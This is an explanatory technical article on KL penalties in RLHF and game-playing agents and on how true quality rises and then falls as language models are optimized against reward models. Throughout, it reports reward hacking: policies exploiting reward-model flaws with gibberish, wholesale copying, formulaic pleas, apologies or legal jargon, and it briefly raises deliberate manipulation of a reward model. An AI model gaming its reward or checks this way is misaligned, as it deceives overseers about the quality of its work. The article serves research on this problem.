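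### What the penalty was meant to do

Ziegler and colleagues wanted the penalty to encourage variety, to keep the model where the reward model's scores are valid, and, in the style tasks, to help define a good continuation.

The link to variety comes from splitting the penalty into two parts:

−λ · KL(π‖π0) = λ · H(π) + λ · (average of log π0(y) under π)

H(π) is the *entropy* of the trained policy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability. Rewarding entropy alone is a common way to keep a policy from settling on a single response. The remaining part rewards responses to which the reference model assigns high probability.

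Ziegler and colleagues printed samples that show what each part of the penalty contributes. They used a classifier of product reviews as a mock reward and trained a model to continue book passages in a way the classifier would rate positive. With no penalty, the model gave the same continuation in all six printed samples, whatever the passage: "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" With a bonus for entropy, the samples varied but were still gibberish. Both models averaged a reward of about +8.0, which means the classifier gave their text a 99.97% probability of being positive. The text stayed readable only with the pull toward the reference.

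One of the methods in *Sequence Tutor* used only the other half of the penalty. It rewarded notes to which the original network gave a high probability, but it didn't reward entropy. The best policy under this reward always chooses the same note in a given situation, so the researchers had to add randomness when they generated melodies. Listeners liked these melodies about as much as those from the best method that used the full penalty.

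The reward model's scores may not be valid for every text because it learns from a limited set of examples. In the simplest setup, labelers compared only continuations written by the reference model, so a policy that writes very different text takes the reward model outside its training data. Ziegler and colleagues also tried to fix this directly by collecting judgments on the policy's latest output throughout the run and retraining the reward model 19 times. This helped with summarization but made little difference in the style tasks.

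In those style tasks, the researchers asked labelers only which continuation was happiest or most descriptive, and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers judge the overall quality of each summary, and they name only the penalty's other two purposes, keeping outputs varied and keeping them close to what the reward model had seen.

The penalty helps keep text fluent but does little to control its content, as a coding error in Ziegler and colleagues' program showed. The error trained the model toward the lowest ratings instead of the highest, while the penalty still kept it close to natural language. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write only fluent, sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent.

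### Choosing a distance instead of a penalty coefficient

In theory, λ determines the optimal policy and therefore its KL divergence from the reference. But Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same λ and different random seeds could end at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. Training also stopped well short of the theoretical optimum. For some experiments, they therefore chose a target divergence and let a simple controller adjust λ during training:

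e = (KL − target)/target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new λ = λ · (1 + 0.1 · e)

If the target is 10 nats and the policy is at 11, e is 0.1 and λ rises by 1%. At 15 nats, e is capped at 0.2 and λ rises by 2%. At that rate, λ takes 35 steps to double, so the penalty changes gradually. The targets were 10 nats for cheerful continuations and 6 for descriptive ones. For summaries, λ was fixed at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

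The controller also adjusts λ automatically to the scale of the reward. Only the ratio of reward to λ affects the optimal policy, so a reward model with scores ten times as large needs a λ ten times as large, and the controller finds that value by holding the KL at its target. The policy's behavior within its 10 nats still depends on the reward model, including its errors.

A limit of 10 nats lets the policy move far from the reference. A policy that always writes one kind of continuation has a divergence of log(1/p), where p is the reference's probability of writing that kind. At 10 nats, the policy could always write a kind of continuation that the reference writes once in 22,000 attempts. The 5,000 comparisons contained 20,000 continuations, so labelers would have seen about one example. A limit of this size excludes text that was certainly absent from the reward model's training data,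 but it allows text about which the reward model has learned almost nothing.

### An incomplete reward and a mistaken one

A game's score is correct, but it doesn't cover the conventions people follow. For example, a driving simulator can detect collisions without error, but Cornelisse and colleagues note that cars trained only to arrive safely might learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. The reward model in RLHF covers far more of what people want, but some of its scores are wrong.

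The three-action example can represent either situation. Suppose again that C, the rare action with a reward of 1.0 in training, is actually worth nothing.

| Penalty coefficient λ | Average reward in training | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| No penalty | 1.00 | 0 |

In a game, C could be an attack that succeeds only if a partner sends matching support. Copies of the agent have learned to send it, so C's score of 1.0 is accurate in self-play, but people do not send it, so C scores zero with them. The designers can discover this by simulating partners who play like people, because the game's rules will then score C correctly. In RLHF, C could be a response that the reward model overrates. Running the reward model again gives the same 1.0, and only new human judgments of responses like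 C can correct that score.

The penalty limits the damage in the example because the overrated action is rare. It doesn't protect against errors about common behavior, as happened with the carbon chains and with Ziegler and colleagues' summaries. Their labelers were told to penalize inaccurate summaries but not copied ones, and checking for copying is a quick way to check accuracy. The trained model copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labelers preferred its Reddit summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time, which the researchers call worrisome. The reference model already copied some of the time, so the trained model could copy more without producing strange text.

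RLHF therefore relies on the reward model's worst errors being on responses the reference rarely gives, an assumption that games do not need. This is reasonable to expect when the reward model has learned from the reference's own output, but less so as researchers add other data. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, collected comparisons of summaries from several sources, including newer versions of the policy, but the penalty still measured distance from the original supervised model.

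### Bounded and unbounded rewards

Scores in the Diplomacy experiments lie between 0 and 1. When rewards have a limited range, a policy close to the reference cannot earn much more than the reference does. Let D be the range, the gap between the highest and lowest possible reward. Let δ be the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of actions. The most favorable change moves a share δ of the probability from the worst action to the best, which gains D · δ. Pinsker's inequality states that δ is at most √(KL/2), so

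gain in average reward ≤ D · √(KL/2)

At a KL divergence of 0.02 nats from the reference, the gain is at most a tenth of the range. At 0.5 nats it is at most half the range, and from 2 nats upward the inequality gives no useful limit, since the gain can never exceed the range. The same limit applies to losses, so if true utility has a limited range, a policy within 0.02 nats of the reference can lose at most a tenth of that range, however inaccurate the reward model is.

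A bounded reward also limits how far a penalized policy moves from its reference. At the optimum, the gain in reward must be at least as large as the penalty, so λ · KL ≤ D · √(KL/2), which gives KL ≤ D²/(2λ²), where D is the reward's range. For this bound to guarantee a divergence of at most 0.02 nats, λ must be at least 5D. Diplomacy agents use a λ of 0.1 or less, and language models often move several nats from their reference, so neither usually operates where Pinsker's inequality is informative. (The figures are not directly comparable, since piKL's penalty covers one turn and the RLHF penalty covers a whole response.) For game agents, the finite range matters more in practice, because it prevents the estimated values of any two moves from differing by more than D.

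Reward models usually have no such ceiling. Ziegler and colleagues' reward model computes its score as a weighted sum of the language model's internal features. They rescaled the scores to mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference model's output, but this does not limit the score of other text. Stiennon and colleagues scored summaries on a log-odds scale, where a 10-point lead over another summary corresponds to a predicted 99.995% chance that a labeler prefers it. Increasing the lead to 20 points raises that chance by less than a hundredth of a percentage point but doubles the policy's gain in reward.

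When rewards are unbounded, a small divergence from the reference model can bring a large gain in reward. Suppose the reference produces a certain response once in a million attempts, and the reward model mistakenly scores it at 1,000. Raising its probability to 1% takes a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats and adds 10 to the average reward, or ten standard deviations of the reference's scores. If rewards had a range of 1, the same change could add at most 0.01.

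### Reasons for staying near the reference

In their work on chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues describe staying close to human play as "desirable in and of itself". An accurate model of a chess player rated 1100 should make that player's mistakes, so the penalty would still be needed even with a better estimate of who is winning.

The reference model in RLHF rarely has this status. Stiennon and colleagues wanted better summaries than their supervised model could write. Labelers preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. If the reward had been perfect, staying near the supervised model would have had little value except to preserve variety. The reference mattered in large part because it marked the region covered by the reward model's training data.

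A small KL divergence is part of the goal when researchers want human-like behavior, and they can check it by measuring how well the agent predicts people. When the goal is a better response, a small divergence is only indirect evidence that the reward is still reliable. The early style tasks fall between these cases because their reference model had learned from books, and resembling a book was part of writing a good continuation.

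### The price of a rare action

The direction of the KL divergence determines how strongly the penalty discourages actions that the reference almost never takes. Suppose the reference gives a move a probability of 10⁻¹², and the trained policy raises it without changing the relative probabilities of the other moves.

| Probability under the trained policy | KL(π‖π0) | KL(π0‖π) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.22 nats | 0.01 nats |
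| 50% | 13.1 nats | 0.69 nats |
| 90% | 24.5 nats | 2.30 nats |

When the policy shifts 1% of its probability from the reference's usual moves to a rare one, KL(π0‖π) rises by 0.01 nats, whichever move receives that 1%. Only KL(π‖π0) keeps growing as that move becomes rarer under the reference.

The direction of the KL penalty can drastically change the optimal policy. Suppose the rare move has a reward of 1, all others have a reward of 0, and λ = 0.1. The best policy then chooses the rare move about twice in 100 million attempts under a KL(π‖π0) penalty, but 90% of the time under a KL(π0‖π) penalty.

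The driving agents of Cornelisse and colleagues use KL(π0‖π), and tree search does so implicitly. This choice is reasonable when the reward is correct, because a maneuver that earns the reward really does reach the destination safely in the simulator, even if people never perform it. The penalty still discourages the car from abandoning what drivers usually do. In RLHF, a response that the reference would almost never write may score highly because of an error in the reward, so penalizing rare responses is an important part of the protection against such errors. RLHF programs with the faulty derivative that Tang and Munos identified in effect apply KL(π0‖π), so they lose much of that protection.

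piKL-Hedge uses KL(π‖π0), the same direction as RLHF, so direction does not neatly separate games from language models. The exact form mattered little to Jacob and colleagues, probably in part because their Diplomacy search considers only a short list of human-like moves, which would normally exclude a one-in-a-trillion move.

### Diplomacy agents also optimize an estimate

The contrast between correct game scores and fallible reward models is weaker in Diplomacy. The final score is correct, but Jacob and colleagues' agent searched only one turn ahead, so it relied on a value network, trained on human games, to estimate the outcome. That network can be wrong about unfamiliar positions, just as a reward model can be wrong about unfamiliar text. The roughly 5% gain in score from a weak anchor might therefore come from protection against the network's errors instead of from better predictions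 of the other players.

The size of the penalty leaves both explanations open. At λ = 0.001, a move with 1,000 times the probability of another under the anchor gets an advantage of only 0.007, on a scale where a win is worth 1. The anchor therefore affects the choice only between moves with almost equal estimated values. The value network is probably not accurate to within 0.007, so some of those differences are noise, and the moves people prefer may well be better. But the same adjustment makes the simulated opponents more realistic, and the agent predicted human orders better with it. The experiment applied one λ to all players, so it cannot separate the two effects. Searches with and without the penalty also used the same value network and the same kind of human-like candidate list, which had already removed most of the strange moves.

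Diplodocus provides better evidence, because Bakhtin and colleagues separated the agent's λ from the values it assumed for other players. The agent chose most of its own moves at λ = 0.0001, where a move 1,000 times as likely under the anchor gains 0.0007. The players it modeled had values up to 0.1, where the same move gains 0.69. The agent was still the strongest in the tests, which suggests that the anchor helps more by predicting other players than by stopping the agent from exploiting errors in its value network. If preventing such exploitation were the main benefit, so weak a penalty on the agent's own moves should have hurt it.

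Errors in the value network still mattered. Bakhtin and colleagues attribute Diplodocus's success partly to its value network, which learned from strong, human-like play and so could correctly judge positions that need precise moves. The penalty helped by producing better training data. This is more like Ziegler and colleagues' retraining of the reward model on new output than like holding a policy near its reference.

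BRBot, which was trained to beat the imitation policy, came closest to the RLHF problem because it learned to exploit errors in its model of human play. Diplodocus addressed this with a better model of its opponents, while the agent itself was almost unrestricted.

In driving, the payoffs don't have to be estimated, because the simulator determines who has crashed and who has arrived. The penalty still reduced at-fault collisions when the cars drove among replayed human drivers, and correcting an inaccurate reward can't explain that. Better coordination with people probably doesn't explain all of it either, because a penalty based on 30 minutes of human data also cut collisions among copies of the same policy, from 1.0% to 0.2%. The cars seem to have learned generally safer habits from the anchor, as well as human conventions.

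### A language model playing a coordination game

The penalty can do the same job with a language model as it does in games. In *The Consensus Game*, Jacob, Shen and colleagues (2023) used piKL to choose among a language model's answers without changing the model. They started from the fact that a model may give an answer when asked a question directly, then classify it as incorrect when asked to check it.

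In this game, the two ways of asking become two players, a generator and a discriminator. A coin toss decides whether the generator must give a correct or an incorrect answer, which it picks from a list. The discriminator sees only the answer and guesses whether the generator was meant to be correct. Both players receive 1 if the guess is right and 0 otherwise. This payoff is bounded and free of error, but it rewards agreement rather than truth. If the question is where Barack Obama was born, the players can get a perfect score by treating "Nairobi" as correct and "Honolulu" as incorrect. A KL penalty for moving away from the language model's initial answers makes the truthful convention more likely, just as a human anchor favors one side in the Left–Right game.

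With λ = 0.1 for both players, the method improved the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 51.9% to 61.4%. Most of this gain came from the generator's initial policy, which compares an answer's probability when the prompt asks for a correct answer with its probability when the prompt asks for an incorrect one. Ranking answers by this comparison alone, before the game began, scored 59.3%. On grade-school mathematics, the method scored 23.0%, about the same as the 22.5% from a majority vote among 20 sampled solutions.

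The anchors matter because they contain all the information about which answers are true. On a test of helpful, honest and harmless answers, the discriminator's initial policy scored 69.2%, but the game reduced this to 61.1% at the default setting. Accuracy rose to 70.6% when the discriminator stayed closer to its initial policy (λ = 1) and the generator had more freedom (λ = 0.01).

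## What happens to true quality as a language model is optimized against a reward model?

In most experiments, true quality rises at first and then falls, while the reward model's scores keep climbing. Stiennon and colleagues showed this in 2020 by asking people to judge summaries from policies trained to different degrees against the same reward model. Other researchers have since replaced the human judges with a second, larger reward model, which is easy enough to run that they could trace the whole curve.

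### Summaries judged by people

In the 2020 experiment, researchers trained a range of policies against an early version of the summarization reward model. They varied the penalty coefficient, so some policies moved much further from the supervised model than others. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, labelers chose them less often than the reward model predicted, and the gap widened. Eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human judgment, so summaries with higher scores tended to be worse.

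Stiennon and colleagues published samples from a policy with a KL divergence of 250 nats. For a summary of 48 tokens, the limit in this task, that is more than 5 nats per token, so a typical token was about 180 times as likely under the policy as under the supervised model. The summary of a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". The other samples follow much the same template, in which somebody "stubbornly" does something, this is "negatively effecting" something else, and the text ends with swearing and a plea for help, often "pls halp". The summaries still convey the rough gist of each post.

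Tests of later reward models suggest where parts of this template came from. People on one Reddit forum tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. Yet adding "What should I do?" to the end of a good summary of such a post raised the 1.3-billion-parameter reward model's score about two times in three. Many other Reddit posts ask for advice, so this bias may do little harm when the model scores ordinary summaries, but a policy trained hard against the model can end every summary with a plea.

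Overoptimization does not require a learned reward. ROUGE is a standard formula that scores a summary by its overlap with a human-written one. When the researchers generated up to 2,048 summaries of a post and kept the one with the highest ROUGE score, quality peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, than when they selected with a reward model.

### Replacing the labelers with a gold reward model

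Tracing the curve in detail takes far more judgments than most researchers can buy from people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward, in place of human judgments. This model labeled the higher-scoring response in each of 100,000 pairs as preferred. They set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. Gold rewards are scaled so that the initial policy averages 0 and one unit is a standard deviation.

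They optimized by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Nearly all the reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty and used KL divergence only to measure how far the policy had moved.

For best-of-n, the divergence has an exact formula. Suppose a response scores higher than a fraction F of the reference model's responses. It wins only if the other n − 1 draws all score lower, so best-of-n sampling multiplies its probability by n · Fⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the winning responses gives

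KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Picking the best of 1,000 responses gives a KL divergence of 5.9 nats from the reference model, and picking the best of 60,000 gives 10.0 nats. Picking the best of n responses makes no response more than n times as likely as it was under the reference model.

The paper's sample answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" show what happens when a weak proxy is used to select answers. Among 10 answers, the one the proxy scored highest was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, it was a description of a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. Among 30,000, it was a pothole, with scores of 0.95 and 0.55. Scores for single questions do not follow the smooth curve that appears in averages. The gold model also scored the pothole above the sponge, and few people would agree, so a gold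 reward only approximates human judgment.

### The formula for the curve

Gao and colleagues wrote their results in terms of d = √KL. They found that the average gold reward R follows

best-of-n sampling: R = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (α − β · log d)

The constants α and β come from fitting each curve to the data. RLHF papers also use β for the penalty coefficient, which is a different quantity. The α term describes the initial gain, and the β term describes how the gain shrinks and then reverses. The reinforcement learning formula fails very close to the reference policy, where it gives an infinite slope.

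The square root has a simple explanation. The penalized objective can never exceed λ · log Z, so the average reward of any policy is at most λ · log Z + λ · KL, whatever the value of λ. If the reference policy's rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, this limits the gain over the reference to σ²/(2λ) + λ · KL. The tightest limit comes from setting λ to σ/√(2 · KL), which gives

gain in average reward ≤ σ · √(2 · KL)

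Quadrupling the divergence can therefore at most double the gain. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves the same bound with a similar argument.

An example with invented constants shows the shape. Take reinforcement learning with α = 1 and β = 0.4.

| KL from the reference (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.71 |
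| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 36 | 6.0 | 1.70 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.79 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0.00 |
| 250 | 15.8 | −1.65 |

The gold reward peaks where the slope is zero, at d = exp(α/β − 1), which is about 4.5 here, or 20 nats of KL divergence. It falls back to its starting level at d = exp(α/β), about 12.2 or 148 nats. The policy keeps about 95% of the best possible gain anywhere between 10 and 36 nats, so stopping training somewhat before or after the peak loses little.

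For best-of-n sampling, true quality peaks at d = α/(2β). With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. The gain disappears at 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion samples per prompt. Compute limits usually keep n far below that.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. The formula then accurately predicted the results of a new experiment with n up to 60,000, or about 10 nats, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to existing data. For reinforcement learning, they could only fit the formula to the early part of runs they had already seen and check it against the rest.

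### Reward-model size, data and policy size

Larger reward models gave higher gold rewards, and the fitted constants changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. In reinforcement learning, a single α fit all the proxies and only β changed. The location of the peak depends exponentially on 1/β, so a small decrease in β moves it a long way. In the example above, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.35 moves the peak from 20 to 41 nats and raises the gold reward there from 1.79 to 2.24. A KL divergence that is safe with one reward model may therefore be far too large with another.

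More comparisons also helped, although Gao and colleagues found no equally simple rule for their effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance at predicting the gold model's choices. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold reward substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons did not improve it.

Aouad and colleagues supply the missing rule, using newer models. Their gold reward model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies, built on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, have 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold reward that each could produce on 128 new prompts. This peak rose linearly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. The rule held for best-of-n sampling and for a direct calculation of the KL-penalized optimum from 8,192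 sampled responses per prompt. It also held when the researchers added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, however, log M fits about as well as its square root.

In their mathematical model, the gain is at most

σ · √(2 · min{KL, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant, and the comparisons carry no information about the others. The most that training can do is find the best of those 2pM. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this ceiling by only 37%. The formula also suggests how far to optimize, because a divergence much above log(pM) cannot bring further gains and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more nats. The experiments did not include training a policy,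 and the researchers name that and human labels as the next things to test.

Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

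### The same KL divergence means different things for different methods

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to raise true quality by the same amount, and also to lower it by the same amount. Stiennon and colleagues had earlier seen part of this when they compared policies with equal average reward. Labelers judged the two methods about equally good, but the policy trained by reinforcement learning was further from the supervised model.

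One reason is that KL divergence counts every change, including those unrelated to quality. Suppose the reference model opens one response in a thousand with a particular harmless phrase, and training makes the policy open every response with it. This adds 6.9 nats but may not change the proxy or gold reward. Best-of-n sampling selects responses only by their proxy scores, so it adds little divergence of this kind. Reinforcement learning updates the policy in steps, each building on the last, and without a penalty its divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

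Conversely, Gao and colleagues point out that a very small but well-aimed change can greatly alter a policy's behavior within a small KL budget. They conclude that KL divergence is a useful scale for following one method but not for comparing methods. The two methods looked more alike when they plotted gold reward against proxy reward. There, reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between proxy and gold but reached a higher peak gold reward.

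### Why the gold reward falls

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided its effects into four kinds, and Gao and colleagues used this classification to interpret their curves.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. Let the proxy reward be U = V + X, where V is true utility and X is an independent error. Selecting for high U selects partly for high V and partly for lucky errors. If both follow bell curves centered on zero, responses with proxy reward u have an average true utility of

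u · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

If the error has a quarter of the variance of true utility, each extra point of proxy reward brings 0.8 points of true utility. True utility keeps rising however hard one optimizes, so noise of this kind can explain why gold reward rises more slowly than proxy reward, but not why it would fall. A fall requires errors with a different distribution or errors that are not independent noise.

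*Extremal* Goodhart happens when optimization produces responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout that data, the reward model learns to reward length, and the policy then writes answers far longer than anyone wants. Gao and colleagues expect this to be the main cause of the downturn and the β term. If so, β shrinks with reward-model size because larger models generalize better to unfamiliar text. This explanation fits the data, but the experiments did not distinguish it from the alternatives.

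In *causal* Goodhart, a feature correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. For example, informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative. The researchers expected this to affect their curves in much the same way as noise. In *adversarial* Goodhart, a policy deliberately manipulates its reward model. The researchers thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that the fitted formulas might not hold for models that can.

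### The same curve without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, still found the same rise and fall in quality. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven penalty coefficients each. OpenAI's GPT-4 judged how often the models' summaries were better than those in the dataset.

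With weak KL penalties, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models performed best after training on only a quarter of the data. After that, KL divergence kept growing and quality declined. The researchers attribute this to an under-constrained objective. DPO's loss depends only on the probabilities of the responses in the dataset, so training can also raise the probability of responses nobody has compared.

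Gao's reinforcement learning formula fitted these results well, with win rate in place of gold reward. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, the shape of Gao's best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The data therefore support a rise and fall in win rate on the scale of √KL, but they don't determine the exact formula.

Model size made a large difference here. The 1-billion-parameter models moved much further from the reference under the same penalty and began to overoptimize almost at once. The 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no overoptimization. This need not conflict with Gao's result on policy size, because in DPO the policy also serves as the reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model.

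In the experiments, an eventual decline in true quality is common, and its timing depends heavily on the reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls this decline "a structural guarantee", which is stronger than the evidence supports. The large IPO model's quality barely declined over the range tested, and in the simple noise model true utility never falls.

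### Newer reward models

Many recent systems use a *generative reward model*, a language model that reads two responses and writes a verdict on which is better. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested such judges on creative writing. Their gold evaluator was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on Reddit votes for stories, and it agreed with 79% of votes it had not seen. They used its verdicts to train judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Each judge then compared new pairs of stories from a policy, and the policy learned from these verdicts through an online version of DPO.

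One policy was trained with a judge that had itself been trained to agree with the gold evaluator. Both models had 4 billion parameters. The policy's Elo rating under the gold evaluator rose to 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. A policy trained with an off-the-shelf judge was rated 542 at that step, so training the judge had become a disadvantage by then.

That judge wrote out its reasoning before each verdict. At every size, judges that did this agreed with the gold evaluator on a fixed set of stories more often than judges that gave only an answer. Yet the answer-only judges produced better policies in seven of eight matched comparisons. At 4 billion parameters, the best policy trained with an answer-only judge reached 961. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the experiment does not show that reasoning itself was harmful. A smaller follow-up with a different evaluator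 was inconclusive.

The result does count against judging a reward model by its accuracy on a fixed test. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that reward models with equal test loss are equally robust to optimization, but Raychev and colleagues found that partly trained reward models could produce better policies than fully trained, more accurate ones. Rafailov and colleagues found that, among models of the same size, accuracy at predicting preferences had no clear relation to the quality of the summaries.

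Policies often exploit flaws as mundane as those found in 2020. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on legal questions learned to add citations and legal jargon. Between training steps 15 and 45, its proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while its accuracy on 84 test examples fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, its accuracy on a larger test had fallen by 43 percentage points.

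The logged KL divergence at step 45 was about 0.007. If that covered whole responses, then by Pinsker's inequality the accuracy of sampled answers could differ from the reference model's by at most 6 percentage points. The drop was larger than that, which suggests that the log recorded an average per token. The KL divergence for a 500-token response would then be 3 to 4 nats.

None of these newer experiments used people to judge the optimized policies. A gold model can make the same mistakes as its proxies, especially when both come from the same family of language models. The measured curve would then understate overoptimization. Gao and colleagues also note that their method leaves out any gap between what labelers choose and what people want.

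### Repeated rounds of RLHF

Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit of repeatedly retraining the reward model on the policy's latest output, as Ziegler and colleagues had done. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, the final gold reward is

R = d · (α − β · log d + β · log k)

In the worked example, four rounds covering a total distance of 4.5 would give a gold reward of about 4.3, compared with 1.79 for a single round. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances can be added together.

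*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy, proxy reward models of 70 million and 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. After one round, the gold score collapsed beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats and became negative. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at high divergences. The gains became small after the third round, and some overoptimization remained under every design tested.

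The best design trained each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far and restarted the policy from the supervised model. The restarts kept the distances from adding up as Gao predicted, and the improvement came from better reward models. Continuing from the previous round's policy matches the formula more closely but worked much worse. Once a policy had overoptimized, its responses lost variety, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. The formula assumes that each round covers only a short distance, but these rounds ran for a fixed 6,000 steps, long enough for the early policies to go well past their peak.

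## Does the penalty prevent overoptimization or only stop it sooner?

A KL penalty could reduce overoptimization by stopping the policy before true quality has fallen far, as a shorter training run or a lower learning rate can. It could also lead training to better policies, with higher true quality than training without the penalty reaches at the same KL divergence. Good evidence shows that the penalty stops training sooner, but the evidence that it leads to better policies is mixed. Several recent methods that let the policy move further from its original reference have beaten a tuned penalty.

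### The same curve, stopped earlier

Gao and colleagues measured the penalty's effect by training a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a reward model of the same size with several values of λ. When they plotted gold reward against KL divergence, all the runs followed the same curve. A larger λ only made the gold reward level off earlier, at a smaller divergence. They compare this to early stopping, which means ending a run while its training reward is still improving.

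In the earlier example with invented constants, a penalty that holds the policy at 10 nats gives a gold reward of 1.71, the same as an unpenalized run stopped there. A weaker penalty that lets the policy reach 100 nats, far past the peak, gives 0.79. Choosing λ therefore requires some measure of true quality, just as choosing when to stop does.

At a given KL divergence, penalized policies had higher proxy rewards than unpenalized ones but no measurable gain in gold reward, so the gap between the two rewards was larger. The researchers therefore set the penalty to zero in their other experiments.

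The theory predicts the higher proxy reward. The penalized optimum has the highest average proxy reward of any policy with the same divergence, because a policy with equal divergence and a higher reward would also score higher on the penalized objective. The penalty discourages changes that don't affect the reward, such as opening every response with the same harmless phrase, so more of the divergence goes into raising the proxy reward. The proxy reward can rise because the responses are better or because the policy exploits the reward model's errors more, and the penalty applies equally to both.

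Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings of the training algorithm, which they mostly left at their defaults. Their runs without a KL penalty also limited KL indirectly, because PPO restricts how far each update can move the policy from a recent version of itself. This makes the policy diverge much more slowly from the initial policy. The indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, and the researchers say they do not know why.

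An idealized calculation explains how a limit on each update can replace a penalty toward the reference. Suppose every update finds the policy that maximizes reward minus μ times the KL divergence from the current policy. According to the closed-form solution, each update multiplies the probability of action a by exp(u(a)/μ) and rescales. After k updates, the policy is

πₖ(a) = π0(a) · exp(k · u(a)/μ) / Z

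This is the optimum under a penalty toward π0 with λ = μ/k. Training without a reference penalty would then pass through the penalized optima from strong penalties to weak ones, and choosing when to stop would be the same as choosing λ. Real training follows this path only roughly, because it estimates updates from samples and because changing the probability of one response also changes others. The lower proxy rewards in Gao and colleagues' unpenalized runs are a sign of this deviation.

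### An entropy bonus is not a substitute

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, tested whether the entropy half of the KL penalty is enough by itself. They had some reason to hope so because SimPO, a relative of direct preference optimization that uses no reference model, works well on fixed sets of comparisons. They show that SimPO's objective can be derived from an entropy bonus scaled by response length.

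For responses of a fixed length, an entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty toward a policy that chooses every token uniformly at random. Under that policy, any given gibberish response is as likely as any given English one, so the bonus does nothing to favor readable text.

The researchers trained open Pythia language models with 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, then used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to compare the results with the dataset's summaries. The smaller model won 30–35% of comparisons after supervised training alone, and well-behaved runs with a KL penalty won about 50–55%. The KL penalty works well at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, but with an entropy bonus at that rate, the smaller model overoptimized whatever the size of the bonus. At 10⁻⁷, training with the bonus gave reasonably good results, but without it, the model also did reasonably well, winning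 about half of its comparisons.

The larger model overoptimized in every run with an entropy bonus and never beat its supervised starting point, even at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸. KL-penalized training still gave strong results at 20 times that rate over the same number of steps. Entropy rose in the overoptimized runs and fell in the good ones, so the bonus may have contributed to the overoptimization.

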